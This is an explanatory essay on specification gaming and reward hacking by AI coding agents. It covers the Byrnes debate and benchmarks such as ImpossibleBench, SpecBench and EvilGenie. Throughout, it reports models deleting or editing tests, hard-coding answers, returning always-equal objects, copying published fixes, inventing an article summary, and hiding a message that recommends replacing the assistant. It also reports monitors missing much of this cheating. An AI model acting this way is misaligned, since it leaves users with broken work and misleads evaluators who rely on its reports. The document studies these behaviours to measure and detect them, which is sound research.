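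Sometimes the training records aren't enough to show which gap is responsible. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless, answered a question about shoplifting with detailed advice. If it had seen few harmful requests in training, it may have learned to be informative even where the designers wanted something else, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told the people who rated answers during training to put helpfulness first, so they may have preferred such advice, in which case the feedback was wrong. One of the model's developers guessed that the ratings for such answers were noisy, with some raters preferring the harmful answer and others not. Shah and colleagues don't decide between these explanations.

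## Which specification does a deleted test satisfy?

By the standard definition, specification gaming must literally satisfy some specification, and it isn't obvious that deleting a failing test satisfies one. The user in the opening example asked for a repair, which the agent didn't make.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made this objection in a 2025 post on *steve2152's Shortform*, a running collection of short posts he began in 2019. At the time, people were sharing examples of lying and cheating by o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, and calling them reward hacking.

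### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes treats reward hacking and specification gaming as two names for one thing: getting a high reward in reinforcement learning through strategies that whoever set up the reward didn't want. The o3 examples came from deployment, when customers use a finished model and nobody computes a reward. (Byrnes allows for occasional user ratings but doubts that they explain the cheating.) He imagines a customer called Harry who writes "Please debug this code. Don't cheat." The model deletes the unit tests instead of fixing the code. Spelled out in premises, the argument runs roughly as follows:

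1. An agent games a specification only if its behaviour scores well on that specification or satisfies it literally.
2. Nobody computes a training reward while Harry uses the model, so the deletion can't score well on one.
3. The deletion doesn't satisfy Harry's words, because removing a test doesn't debug the code.
4. The deletion doesn't earn a good evaluation from Harry either, because he didn't want cheating.
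5. No other specification applies.

The model therefore disobeyed its specification rather than gaming it, because Harry had told it not to cheat.

The argument is compatible with o3 having cheated in training. Another participant in the thread, Zach Stein-Perlman, quoted a statement by the AI company Anthropic about its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes wrote special cases to pass particular tests. Anthropic attributed this to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Byrnes replied that he was now much more sympathetic to the claim that reward hacking in training might explain o3's cheating, but he still thought a customer would be wrong to say that o3 had "reward-hacked by editing the unit tests". A model can learn a habit because the behaviour scored well in training, yet earn no score for repeating it in Harry's project.

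Premise 3 depends on the wording of the request. Rauno Arike, replying in the same thread, agreed that deleting tests after "Please debug this code" is a plain failure to follow instructions. But if the prompt were "Please rewrite my code and get all tests to pass", Arike would call the deletion specification gaming, because it satisfies the prompt in an unintended way. If that prompt also said "Don't cheat", Arike calls it a corner case, and the classification depends on what those words imply.

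Even Arike's version is ambiguous. "All tests" could mean the tests that existed when the user wrote the request or the tests that exist when the agent finishes. On the first reading, the agent failed, because the deleted test never passed. On the second, it succeeded, and it would also have succeeded by deleting the whole suite, since no test would be left to fail. The deletion therefore satisfies the request only on a reading that hardly any user intends and that a competent programmer would reject.

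### Four candidates for the letter

The argument depends on premise 5 more than it seems to. Byrnes asks which objective the deletion scores highly on, but he considers only Harry's words and Harry's later opinion. A coding task can involve up to four explicit statements or measures of success, set by different people: the written request, the test suite, an evaluator's score and the reward used in training.

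The user writes the request, and the agent can always see it. Byrnes says that tampering with tests doesn't satisfy a request to debug code. Programming conventions strengthen his case because they forbid deleting a test to get a pass, even when the user doesn't mention cheating. *Respect the Spec*, a web article about programming with language models, counts some parts of a software project as part of its specification, including public interfaces that other programs rely on. It advises programmers to find out whether a failing test is right instead of deleting it to make the suite pass. Occasionally the specification should change, but that should be a deliberate decision rather than a way to finish a task.

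The user or the project's earlier developers write the test suite, and the agent can usually read it and often edit it. Deleting a test does not satisfy the suite as supplied, because removing a requirement is different from meeting it. Code with hard-coded answers does pass the supplied suite.

The evaluator is whoever scores the agent's work, such as researchers running a benchmark or a company that accepts new code only after an automated test run. The agent may know all, part or none of the scoring rule. Whether deleting a test raises the score depends on how the evaluator computes it. Suppose nine of ten tests pass and the agent deletes the failing one. The score rises from 90 to 100 if it is the percentage of remaining tests that pass, but stays at nine if it is the number of passing tests. The deletion also gains nothing if the evaluator restores the original test files before running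 them.

Deleting a test satisfies the rule "run the tests and count failures" only if the test files are inputs to the rule, in which case the agent has doctored an input. If the files are part of the rule, the agent has replaced the rule instead of satisfying it. The same question came up in a discussion under Alex Turner's *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, which separates gaming a task from trying to maximise the reward signal itself. A commenter recalled a model that had to minimise the time a function took and overwrote the timer so that it returned zero. Another commenter replied that the timer was an input to the reward function, like a camera, rather than a part of it, but granted that there are probably edge cases.

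The model's developer sets the training reward. The agent learns from the reward's effects but doesn't need to see the code that computes it, and in ordinary use there is no such reward to earn. Deleting the test would still have earned reward in training if the developer scored whatever test files the agent left behind, but not if the developer used hidden tests that the agent couldn't reach.

A model that can't see a scoring rule may still guess at one. In reasoning that OpenAI published from a test about falsifying logs, one model speculated that another language model might judge how believable its answer was, or that the scoring might look for certain keywords. It referred to "the evaluation" in one place and "the training environment" in another. The people who run a task know whether it is for evaluation or training, but a model in the middle of it may have no way to tell.

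### Five acts against four specifications

Suppose the request for the date function in the opening example is "Debug this code", and the developer had trained the agent with hidden tests that covered many other dates and that it could not access. The evaluator runs the test files as the agent left them and looks for failures. The table shows which specifications each act satisfies, and the last column concerns the reward the act would have earned in training. In the first four acts, the function still miscounts. In the fifth, the function is correct and the earlier test about 1900 is wrong.

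| Act | Written request | Suite as supplied | Evaluator's score | Training reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting the failing test | No | No | Yes | No |
| Rewriting its expected value to match the wrong answer | No | No | Yes | No |
| Hard-coding the answers that the supplied tests expect | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Making every comparison return true | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Correcting a wrong test openly | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

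In some programming languages, an object can define what counts as equal to it, so an agent can make every comparison return true by having its function return an object defined as equal to everything. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, includes this trick among its examples of cheating on tasks. Restoring the original test files doesn't help, because the agent hasn't changed them, and the trick also defeats hidden tests if they use the ordinary comparison.

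The first four acts all leave the user with a broken function, so each "yes" in those rows marks a specification met in letter but not in intent. The written request has no "yes" in those rows because it asks for working code, which is also what the user wants. Only the honest act satisfies it. Byrnes is right that none of these agents gamed the request. But deleting the test does satisfy the evaluator's score, so an agent can game the score while violating the request.

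Adding "don't cheat" doesn't affect which specification a deleted test satisfies, because it changes only the request, which the deletion already failed, and leaves the tests and the scoring rule as they were. Researchers can also build tasks in which the tests contradict the instructions, so that an agent can satisfy only one of them. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* describes a similar case, in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked models to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster without changing what it did. After several failed attempts, OpenAI's o1-preview replaced the script's work with a copy of the reference model plus some random noise, to "simulate" the training. This broke the instruction to preserve the script's behaviour, and it could only have been worth doing to satisfy some other measure.

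The last row shows a problem with using the supplied suite as the only specification. The agent that corrects the 1900 test fails that suite, while the agent that hard-codes its answers passes. An evaluator who restored the original files to catch deletions would also fail the honest correction.

### Scores that nobody trains on

Byrnes could accept the table and still refuse to call the deletion gaming, because his definition requires a reward in reinforcement learning and an evaluator's score need not be one. Kei, a participant in Byrnes's thread, answered this point by writing that people commonly use both terms for undesired behaviour that scores highly on an evaluation, whether or not the evaluation happens during training. Kei's examples included OpenAI's description of o1-preview solving a security challenge in an unintended way, and an Anthropic study in which a model gave a wrong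 answer because that answer matched the function that checked answers.

Common usage doesn't settle much, since that is what Byrnes was complaining about. Kei made a better argument later in the exchange. Suppose you build a practice environment for a friend, with a goal in mind and an automatic score. Your friend runs a model in it, and the model gets a high score by doing something you didn't want. Kei argued that it would be strange if you couldn't say whether the model had gamed your environment until your friend told you whether the score was used in training. The model's actions, the score and your purpose are the same either way.

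This seems right as an argument about specification gaming, since the 2020 definition mentions an objective and an intended outcome but not reward. It is less persuasive about "reward hacking", since that term explicitly refers to reward. Byrnes replied that the classic examples all involve something that really does score the behaviour highly, such as the points the CoastRunners boat collected. An evaluation also supplies a real score. There is no evaluation in Harry's case, as Byrnes tells it, and Kei admitted to being hesitant about using either term when somebody simply prompts a model. Kei wrote that an agent that edits tests without fooling the user isn't gaming, even on a definition that counts the user's belief that the work is done.

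Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, later built a set of experiments on the broader definition. The lead author, Kei Nishimura-Gasparian, appears to be the Kei of the thread. An action counts as gaming if the model's developers or users didn't intend it and it scores highly on an evaluation function. The paper covers eight settings, five of them unrelated to coding, and in some the evaluator's score is quite explicit:

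- A sales agent has to log confirmed sales with a tool that adds up its total, but the valid sales fall short of its quota. It games the task if it reaches the quota by logging an invalid sale, such as one that belongs to a colleague.
- A data-entry agent has to complete a set of tasks, one of which has an empty description. The prompt mentions that a loose check will confirm only that every task has an answer in the right format. In one run, Claude 3.7 Sonnet read the scoring file and then invented a summary of an article that didn't exist.

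Another setting, in which an email assistant decides which messages its user should read, is harder to fit to the definition. One message recommends replacing the assistant with a better product. The experiment measures how much more often the model tells the user to ignore that message than a similar one about replacing a different product. The reasoning is that a model that cares about high ratings would hide the message. But the description of the setting mentions no score that rises when the assistant hides the message. If no such score exists, the researchers have measured behaviour that a plausible evaluation would reward, and Byrnes's question about what the model is scoring highly on applies again.

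Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that telling models not to exploit particular features of a task substantially reduced gaming but did not eliminate it. Byrnes would have to call the remaining cases violations of an instruction. They also count as gaming under the paper's definition, because a model that disobeys the prompt still scores highly.

In a footnote that a commenter quotes under *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, METR follows the convention of calling any cheating on tasks reward hacking, but adds that the model "doesn't receive any reward corresponding to its scores on our evaluations". METR takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned in training that cheating brought higher reward, and carried the habit over to similar tasks. Someone replying to the comment welcomes the clarification but doubts the inference, because other kinds of training could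 produce the same behaviour.

### Task gaming and misspecified-reward exploitation

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* proposes to end the argument by splitting the term in two. Task gaming is cheating on a task given in the model's instructions. An observer can identify it from the task and the behaviour, without knowing how the model was trained. Misspecified-reward exploitation occurs when reinforcement learning strengthens behaviour that scores highly under the training reward but that the developers would not have wanted to reward. It involves a model, the reward function that trained it, and the reward function the developers would have wanted, so nobody can diagnose it from the model's behaviour alone.

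Harry's deleted tests are task gaming under this scheme, but that label implies nothing about what caused the deletion. The definition of task gaming is looser than the 2020 definition of specification gaming because it covers cheating and shortcuts without requiring the agent to satisfy anything to the letter. It therefore includes a case that Byrnes rightly excludes from the stricter category. But someone then has to decide what counts as cheating, and the requirement of literal satisfaction was supposed to make that decision easier.

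The two often coincide, but each also occurs without the other. If Anthropic's account of Claude 3.7 Sonnet is correct, the model's training rewarded special-casing that the developers didn't want, and the model then cheated on users' tasks in the same way.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a misspecified reward that did not involve cheating on tasks. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's responses rose by 175 percent, and "gremlin" by 52 percent. The increase was traced to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5 percent of responses but 66.7 percent of the mentions of "goblin". OpenAI had trained this personality with a reward meant to encourage playful, nerdy language. In 76.2 percent of the datasets the company audited, the reward tended to score answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than answers to the same problems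 that did not.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words increased at nearly the same relative rate without them. OpenAI suggests that the habit spread partly because some of the model's own outputs were used in later training. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it showed the same tendency to mention goblins. A goblin metaphor may irritate a user who asked for help with a spreadsheet, but the model can still do the spreadsheet properly, so a search for gamed tasks would not have found the fault.

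*Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment on the reverse case, using GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The researchers gave it programming problems with visible tests, one of which was wrong, so only a special-cased solution could pass them all. Their first prompt urged the model to pass the tests even by special-casing, and it special-cased 28 percent of the time. They removed every special-cased solution, checking by hand and with another model. They then trained the model on the remaining honest solutions, but replaced the original prompt with one that didn't encourage special-casing.

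On new problems of the same kind, the trained model special-cased more often than it had before training. When the researchers kept the original prompt during training, the rate fell, as one would expect from training on honest work. They attribute the increase to the written reasoning that came with the solutions. Half of it mentioned the tests, and 32 percent stated an intention to pass them. In their account, the model learned to reason about passing tests even when nothing prompted it to, and this outweighed the effect of the honest solutions.

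The result shows only that this can happen. The final dataset had just 146 examples, and the researchers say that this mechanism is "almost certainly not" why leading models cheat. The same data lowered the rate of special-casing in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which was high to begin with. The labels were correct about the final code, which was all they were meant to cover, but a developer who also wanted the model to reason honestly would say that the training had approved the wrong examples. Whether the training signal was misspecified therefore depends on what the developer wanted it for.

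Whether sycophancy, the tendency of models to flatter users and agree with them, counts as reward hacking can depend on what the reward was meant to achieve. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* lists it as misspecified-reward exploitation when a reward model scores flattery higher than the developers intended. Byrnes says that sycophancy learned from users' choices isn't reward hacking unless the average user dislikes it, and he guesses that the average user likes quite a lot of it. Flattery serves the reward's purpose if the reward was supposed to capture what users enjoy, but defeats it if the developers wanted users to get accurate answers.

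Separating the two terms helps developers choose a remedy for cheating. If cheating always came from faulty rewards, they could concentrate on repairing rewards and test environments. But they may need to make models more willing to admit failure if cheating can also come from, for example, a general persistence that honest training strengthened. The distinction would matter less for a model that pursued reward for its own sake, since training would be another task for it to cheat on. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* maintains that nobody has observed such a model, and recommends reserving "reward hacking" for exploiting misspecified rewards. Arike made a similar proposal, using "specification gaming" for the wider category.

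### How much of the example survives

We can classify deleting a test as specification gaming by naming the specification it satisfies, but almost any failure satisfies some specification if we can choose the specification afterwards. For example, a program left half-repaired may still run, which satisfies "produce a program that runs", but nobody would call that gaming. The specification therefore has to be one that somebody set before the agent acted and was using to judge success.

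The opening example meets this condition. The user asked for a repair but relied on the test run to find out whether it had worked. The agent disobeyed the request, failed the suite it was given, and gamed the check that the user trusted. If the agent had said it was deleting the test because it couldn't fix the function, the run would still have ended without failures, but the user wouldn't have taken that as a sign of success. Harry's story includes no test run and no one who relies on one. As told, it is plain disobedience, and Byrnes is right to exclude it from the category.

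Hard-coded answers are a better textbook example than a deleted test because they pass the tests as the user wrote them, so there are no edited files to argue about. The example still needs to name the specification they satisfy, because neither hard-coding answers nor deleting a test satisfies "debug this code".

These descriptions also require different evidence. Harry's prompt and a record of the changed files are enough to show that the model disobeyed him. Showing that it gamed a check requires finding out how the work would be judged, and blaming a misspecified reward requires evidence about training that a customer almost never has.

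## How experiments separate gaming from honest failure

Researchers who build a test environment write the scoring check and can record everything the agent does, but they still have to decide which runs count as gaming. Some judge by the result, such as whether the finished program passes tests the agent never saw. Others judge by what the agent did along the way. This choice in effect defines gaming, so the same run can count as gaming under one definition and as honest failure, or even success, under another.

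### Tests that contradict the task

*ImpossibleBench* uses tasks that an agent can pass only by cheating, so nobody has to judge each run. It takes self-contained programming puzzles from LiveCodeBench and real faults in public software projects from SWE-bench, then alters the tests so that they contradict the written task. In the "one-off" version, a single test expects a wrong answer. In the "conflicting" version, the correct test stays and a second test expects a different answer for the same input, so no ordinary function can pass both. The instructions tell the agent to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test is wrong. An agent that follows these instructions scores zero, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

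GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54 percent of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9 percent of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. When the researchers hid the SWE-bench tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero, which suggests the agents had been responding to the tests rather than passing by luck.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the altered tests, and some of its alterations failed to make the task impossible. For SWE-bench, the researchers ran each altered suite against the known correct repair and the unrepaired code, and discarded any suite that either version passed. This removed 8.8 percent of the one-off alterations and 3.4 percent of the conflicting ones. They skipped the check for LiveCodeBench because they had no standard solutions for it, but GPT-5 passed only 2.9 percent of the tasks there, so the benchmark can't contain many false alarms for that model.

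The agents cheated by editing the tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs, returning objects that count as equal to anything, or writing functions that tracked earlier calls so they could return different outputs for the same input. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited tests in more than 79 percent of their passing runs, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods in more than 14 percent of theirs. A search for edited test files would therefore catch most of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder but miss much of it by GPT-5 and o3.

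The pass rate does not show whether the user got a working repair and an honest account of it. In one passing run, Claude Sonnet 3.7 correctly repaired a fault in a machine-learning library, then found that one test still failed. It worked out that the test was illogical, reversed its condition, and told the user in its summary that it had changed the test because the test rested on a wrong assumption. The model disobeyed its instructions, which had told it to stop in such a case, but the user got both the repair and the honest account, as with the agent that corrects the 1900 test. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) object in *EvilGenie* that many of the hacks in *ImpossibleBench* are corrections of this kind, which would arguably be desirable if the instructions hadn't forbidden them.

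A pass also doesn't show why the agent broke the written task. In another run, the task was to stop a program from relying on two outdated option names, but the altered test passed only if an outdated name took priority over its replacement. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote the code correctly. After the test failed, it reversed the priority and justified the change as backward compatibility. The researchers say it is unclear whether the model made up this justification or misunderstood the task. Claude Opus 4, which they had asked to look for cheating, accepted the justification. Such monitors caught 86 to 89 percent of the cheating on LiveCodeBench tasks but only 42 to 65 percent on SWE-bench tasks.

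Cheating rates also depend on whether the agent can stop. In the main runs, the harness kept reporting failed tests for a fixed number of turns, and an agent that had decided the task was impossible couldn't end the exchange. When agents could hand the task to a human and leave, GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent and o3's from 49 to 12. Claude Opus 4.1's rate changed much less. Gomez's experiment with a tool for reporting defects had a similar result, so a cheating rate from an impossible task partly measures how agents behave when they have no approved way to give up.

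### Held-out tests, judges and edited files

Gabor and colleagues tested whether agents also cheat on tasks that can be solved, as most tasks outside the laboratory can. They took 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems and gave each agent a folder with the problem, an empty solution file, the test cases and the script that runs them. The agent could change any of these files. The researchers held back 30 percent of the tests for each problem, up to ten, without telling the agent. A correct program should pass both sets of tests, a program that memorises answers should pass only the visible set, and an honest failure should fail some visible tests.

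They ran three commercial agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Fourteen submissions passed only the visible tests. Gabor and colleagues read all fourteen and found:

- seven cases of gaming;
- three "heuristic" solutions, which suit many of the tests without solving the general problem (one program in the study worked out small inputs properly and printed zero for large ones);
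- three correct programs that were too slow for a large held-out test;
- one honest program that missed an edge case.

Only half of the programs that failed a held-out test were therefore outright cases of gaming. The four honest programs each failed one held-out test, so a more lenient threshold might have cleared them, but it would also have cleared any program that mixes real code with a few memorised answers.

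Hidden tests also missed some cases of gaming. Claude Code wrote three heuristic solutions that passed both the visible and hidden tests. The researchers had drawn the hidden tests at random from the same suite as the visible ones, so any kind of input that was poorly covered in the suite was likely to be missing from both. Claude Code also hard-coded answers to some tests and still failed other visible ones. A researcher who looked only at test results would have classified those runs as honest failures.

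The second detector was a language model that read the problem and the finished program. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one submission as gaming and missed no known case. It also correctly identified every honest program that the held-out tests had flagged, and it didn't mistake slow programs for gaming. The held-out tests therefore added little.

This result is good, but the evidence is limited because the judges were tested on only 12 confirmed cases. People reviewed the submissions that at least one detector had flagged and spot-checked a few of the others, so a cheat that every detector missed would usually have been counted as honest. The result also may not extend to large projects, since contest programs are short. The monitors in *ImpossibleBench* did about as well as these judges on short programs but much worse on large projects.

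The judge's known misses came from problems where a test had the wrong expected answer. The judge couldn't see the tests, so it took code written to match that answer for an honest mistake. That was a reasonable reading of the code without the test, which was the specification the code satisfied.

The third detector looked for changed test files and found them only in Gemini CLI's runs. In one run the agent edited the test script to remove its time limit, although the program it submitted was correct and passed the original script. In five others it deleted the test script after its program had passed. One log shows that the agent planned from the start to solve the problem, run the tests and then delete the test file. Gabor and colleagues suspect that its training had taught it to clean up after itself. They class these deletions as misbehaviour but not as reward hacking, because the agent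 had already earned the score. A list of changed files would not distinguish these deletions from the opening example, in which the agent deletes a failing test, because it would not show whether the program had passed before the deletion.

Nine of the 154 problems had tests that rejected valid answers. One asked for any pair of numbers with a certain property, and for the simplest input the tests accepted only 20250126 and 1, though infinitely many pairs would work. On these nine, Codex hard-coded answers in 44 percent of runs and Claude Code in 33 percent, compared with 0.7 and 2.1 percent on the other 145. In the closest comparison from *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated on about 0 percent of the altered LiveCodeBench problems and Claude Sonnet 4 on about 5 percent. Gabor and colleagues suggest that models are more likely to hard-code an answer that is valid but arbitrary than one that is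 false. Nine problems are too few to establish this. If it is true, some of what these benchmarks count as gaming is an agent supplying the only valid answer that an overly strict test accepts, which does little harm to the task's purpose.

### The gap on long tasks

Zhao and colleagues chose their hidden tests more deliberately. In each of the 30 *SpecBench* tasks, an agent writes a whole system, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests exercise one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. The written specification states that users will combine them, and a reference program for each task passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate. This is a practical stand-in for the formal gap between the proxy and the intended objective, and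 they read any positive value as gaming.

Two of their cases have large gaps for different reasons. Codex was supposed to write a compiler for the C programming language. It ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that recognises each test program and prints the stored result. This program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. In the other case, an agent wrote a database that passed every visible test but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Each type of query worked alone, but the agent had written the features separately and never connected them, so the code for grouping results, for instance, couldn't find columns that came from joining two tables. Zhao and colleagues say that this was not deliberate hacking, yet it contributes 65 points to their measure.

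The record of the compiler run allows a sharper test than intent, which is whether the defect itself raised the score. The agent worked inside a search loop, an outer program that asks for many versions and keeps the one with the best visible score. An earlier version was a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The loop discarded it in favour of the table, which scored 44 points higher on the visible tests because it gave up on compiling. In the database, the working features raised the score, and the missing connections between them did not lower it. Both programs were selected by a search process, and both satisfy the visible tests while defeating their purpose, but only the table was selected because of its defect.

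Zhao and colleagues sorted the programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Features that didn't work together caused many more of the problems. This may help explain why *SpecBench* and *ImpossibleBench* reach different conclusions about whether more capable models game more. Stronger models write programs whose features work together better, so a measure that mostly reflects failures of this kind would fall even if deliberate exploits became more common. The worst gaps grow by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, though size explains only about a fifth of the variation. Ordinary incompetence would produce the same trend, because large programs have more parts to connect.

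Adding tests can suggest which gaps reflect incompetence. When Zhao and colleagues let agents see tests that combined features, the gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could connect the features once the tests rewarded it. The gap rose by 25 points on the compiler task and barely changed on several others. They conclude that some combinations are hard to get right.

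They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under continuous human supervision and independently of *SpecBench*. It passed 97.8 percent of the visible tests and 83.3 percent of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the drop came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The large public test suite used to guide its development contained only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues take the 14.5-point gap as evidence that reward hacking extends to supervised work. It is more natural to say that nobody noticed the missing error detection because nobody had tested it, an oversight that human programmers also made in earlier compilers.

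An earlier study by the same group, appended to the paper, has the same difficulty. Agents had to speed up small pieces of code for graphics processors, and the study counted a result as hacking if the piece ran faster alone but didn't speed up the full training job that used it. By that rule, 73.8 percent of the optimisations were hacks. Some did exploit the measurement, but honest engineering also often produces a faster component that doesn't speed up the whole.

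### What the agent did on the way

*The Verification Horizon* treats reward hacking as a special case of a false positive, a wrong solution that passes the tests. Ordinary false positives arise passively because the tests cover too little, whereas hacking requires the agent to actively exploit something. Final test results can't distinguish the two, so the Qwen Team had an automated reviewer read the full record of each run: commands, files opened, edits and network requests. The reviewer sorted suspicious behaviour by the model Qwen-Turbo on training tasks into seven classes, and a run could fall into several.

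| Behaviour | Share of runs | Pass rate of those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the code to the visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the project's history for the fix | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Deciding what to submit by guessing how the grader works | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Changing the test configuration or its environment | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking for information about the fix in outside sources | 7.0% | 61.7% |
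| Retrieving the finished fix itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Changing tests or their expected outputs | 3.7% | 47.3% |
| *All runs* | | 60.0% |

Of the seven kinds of trick, only the two that involve outside lookup correlate with a higher pass rate. The Qwen Team had already removed later project history and blocked some other leaks, and it attributes the poor results of the other five to these measures. Another possible explanation is that agents turn to tampering when an honest attempt is going badly, in which case those runs would have had low pass rates anyway. The correlations are all weak, and they don't show whether a trick helped the run in which it appeared.

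The paper calls these behaviours "hacking-susceptible", and its examples justify the cautious term. One agent acknowledged that it shouldn't modify the tests, then created a separate test file to reproduce the bug it was fixing. Programmers do this routinely, but the reviewer classified it as changing the tests because a leftover file could affect the evaluation. The only evidence against another agent was its reasoning, in which it wondered whether the grader would replace the project's test files and considered that when deciding whether to restore one.

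The Qwen Team then used a monitor of this kind during training and penalised runs that matched a list of suspicious patterns, which the team kept updating. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of runs that passed and also triggered the monitor fell from 28.57 to 0.56 percent, while the share that passed without triggering it rose from 40.22 to 60.53 percent. The total pass rate therefore fell from about 69 to about 61 percent, so the monitored model would have looked worse on test results alone. However, the same monitor supplied both the penalty and the measurement. Training could have taught the model to avoid the listed patterns, and the final figures can't rule out shortcuts that weren't on the list.

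### Retrieving a known fix

Many coding benchmarks reuse bugs that someone has already fixed. Jain reports in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* that the coding-tool company Cursor had a model audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder variant of SWE-bench. The auditor saw the problem and the agent's actions but not whether the run had passed. It concluded that 63 percent of the successful runs had retrieved the fix. The agent found the published fix on the web in 57 percent of all runs and in the project's own history in 9 percent.

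Cursor then removed the history and blocked web access except for downloading necessary software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 percent, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7 to 54.0 percent. An older model, Opus 4.6, lost less than a point. Cursor has a stake in the subject because it promotes its own private benchmark, but it also reported that its own model had the largest drop.

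If 63 percent of Opus 4.8's successes were retrievals, they accounted for about 55 of its 87 points. Blocking retrieval lowered its score by only 14 points. Assuming that the audited runs resemble the scored ones, the model could solve roughly three-quarters of the problems whose answers it looked up. A drop in score therefore underestimates how often agents retrieve answers, while an audit overestimates how much their scores depend on retrieval.

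The 20 tasks in Gui's environment came from three large projects, including the Linux kernel, and the agents could read the code but not change it. Eight models attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline. There was no known fix to retrieve, so a measure based on results would have recorded no gaming. Gui instead graded attempts by how far they went beyond where an engineer would normally look: seeking later versions of the code, searching the project's raw storage, and searching the rest of the machine. In one run, a DeepSeek model suspected that it was in a benchmark and that the repair might still be stored somewhere. After several failed searches, it wrote, "Let me try another approach to get the answer".

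Gui counts attempts to cheat using explicit rules about which behaviour is innocent. Listing the whole project history with a routine command doesn't count, because engineers do it all the time. Neither does reproducing a repair from memory, even if the model saw it in training. In one task about a build system failure, every model that inspected the installed packages matched one of the suspicious patterns. Gui attributes those matches to ordinary engineering. One of them was Claude Opus 4.8's only match, so the model would otherwise have been counted as cheating.

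Under the 2020 definition, retrieving a published solution can be gaming even if nobody forbade it, because the definition doesn't require a broken rule. The boat in CoastRunners, for example, broke no rule by staying in the lagoon. Phan and colleagues point out that looking up a published solution can be an ordinary service to a user. But the benchmark is meant to measure how well a model can repair unfamiliar code. A copied repair earns the score without demonstrating that ability, so it games the evaluation.

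This answer makes the classification depend on what the evaluator wanted to measure, which evaluators don't always state. Jain grants that some evaluations are meant to test how well an agent uses everything around it, so broad access is part of the task. The exemption for memory has a related problem, because a repair recalled from training is no better evidence that a model can derive one than a repair copied from the web. In one of Gui's runs, a GLM model recalled that a published repair existed, tried to download it, failed, and then worked out a repair from the code. The attempted download counts against the model, but recalling the repair word for word would not have. That makes sense as a rule about conduct, but a benchmark meant to measure repair skill would have to exclude both recalled and copied repairs.

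### Four programs under four checks

No study ran every kind of check on the same programs, but it is fairly clear what results the checks would give for four of the cases above.

| Case | Hidden tests | Search for changed test files | Judge reading the final code | Review of the agent's actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that looks up stored outputs | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged | Flagged |
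| Database whose features don't combine | Flagged | Not flagged | Probably not flagged | Not flagged |
| Correct program, test files deleted afterwards | Not flagged | Flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| Working repair copied from the web | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |

Hidden tests cannot distinguish the compiler from the database, because both fail on new inputs. A search for changed files finds only the deletion, which gained the agent nothing, and misses the compiler, the clearest case of gaming in these studies. Reviewing the agent's actions flags the most cases, but someone then has to decide that deleting a test is cheating if it has not yet passed and careless cleanup if it has. Combining the checks helps where they fail for different reasons. If a program fails hidden tests and a reader finds stored answers in its code, poor generalisation is an unlikely explanation.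 The copied repair stays in dispute whatever the checks find, because people can agree on what the agent did and still disagree about the benchmark's purpose.

### What classification does to a score

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a result can depend on how cheating is scored. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some of the tasks. Its estimated horizon was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures, 71 hours if they were discarded, and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR called none of the three estimates robust.

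Each way of scoring a cheating run relies on a guess about what the model would have done without cheating. Counting the run as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have completed the task honestly, but Opus 4.8 seems to have looked up many repairs that it could have worked out. Discarding the run assumes that the tasks on which models cheat are no harder than the rest. Gui found that more models tended to try to cheat on harder tasks, and if GPT-5.6 Sol behaved similarly, discarding its cheating runs would remove mostly hard tasks and inflate the estimate. Counting the run as a success credits the model with a skill it may not have used.

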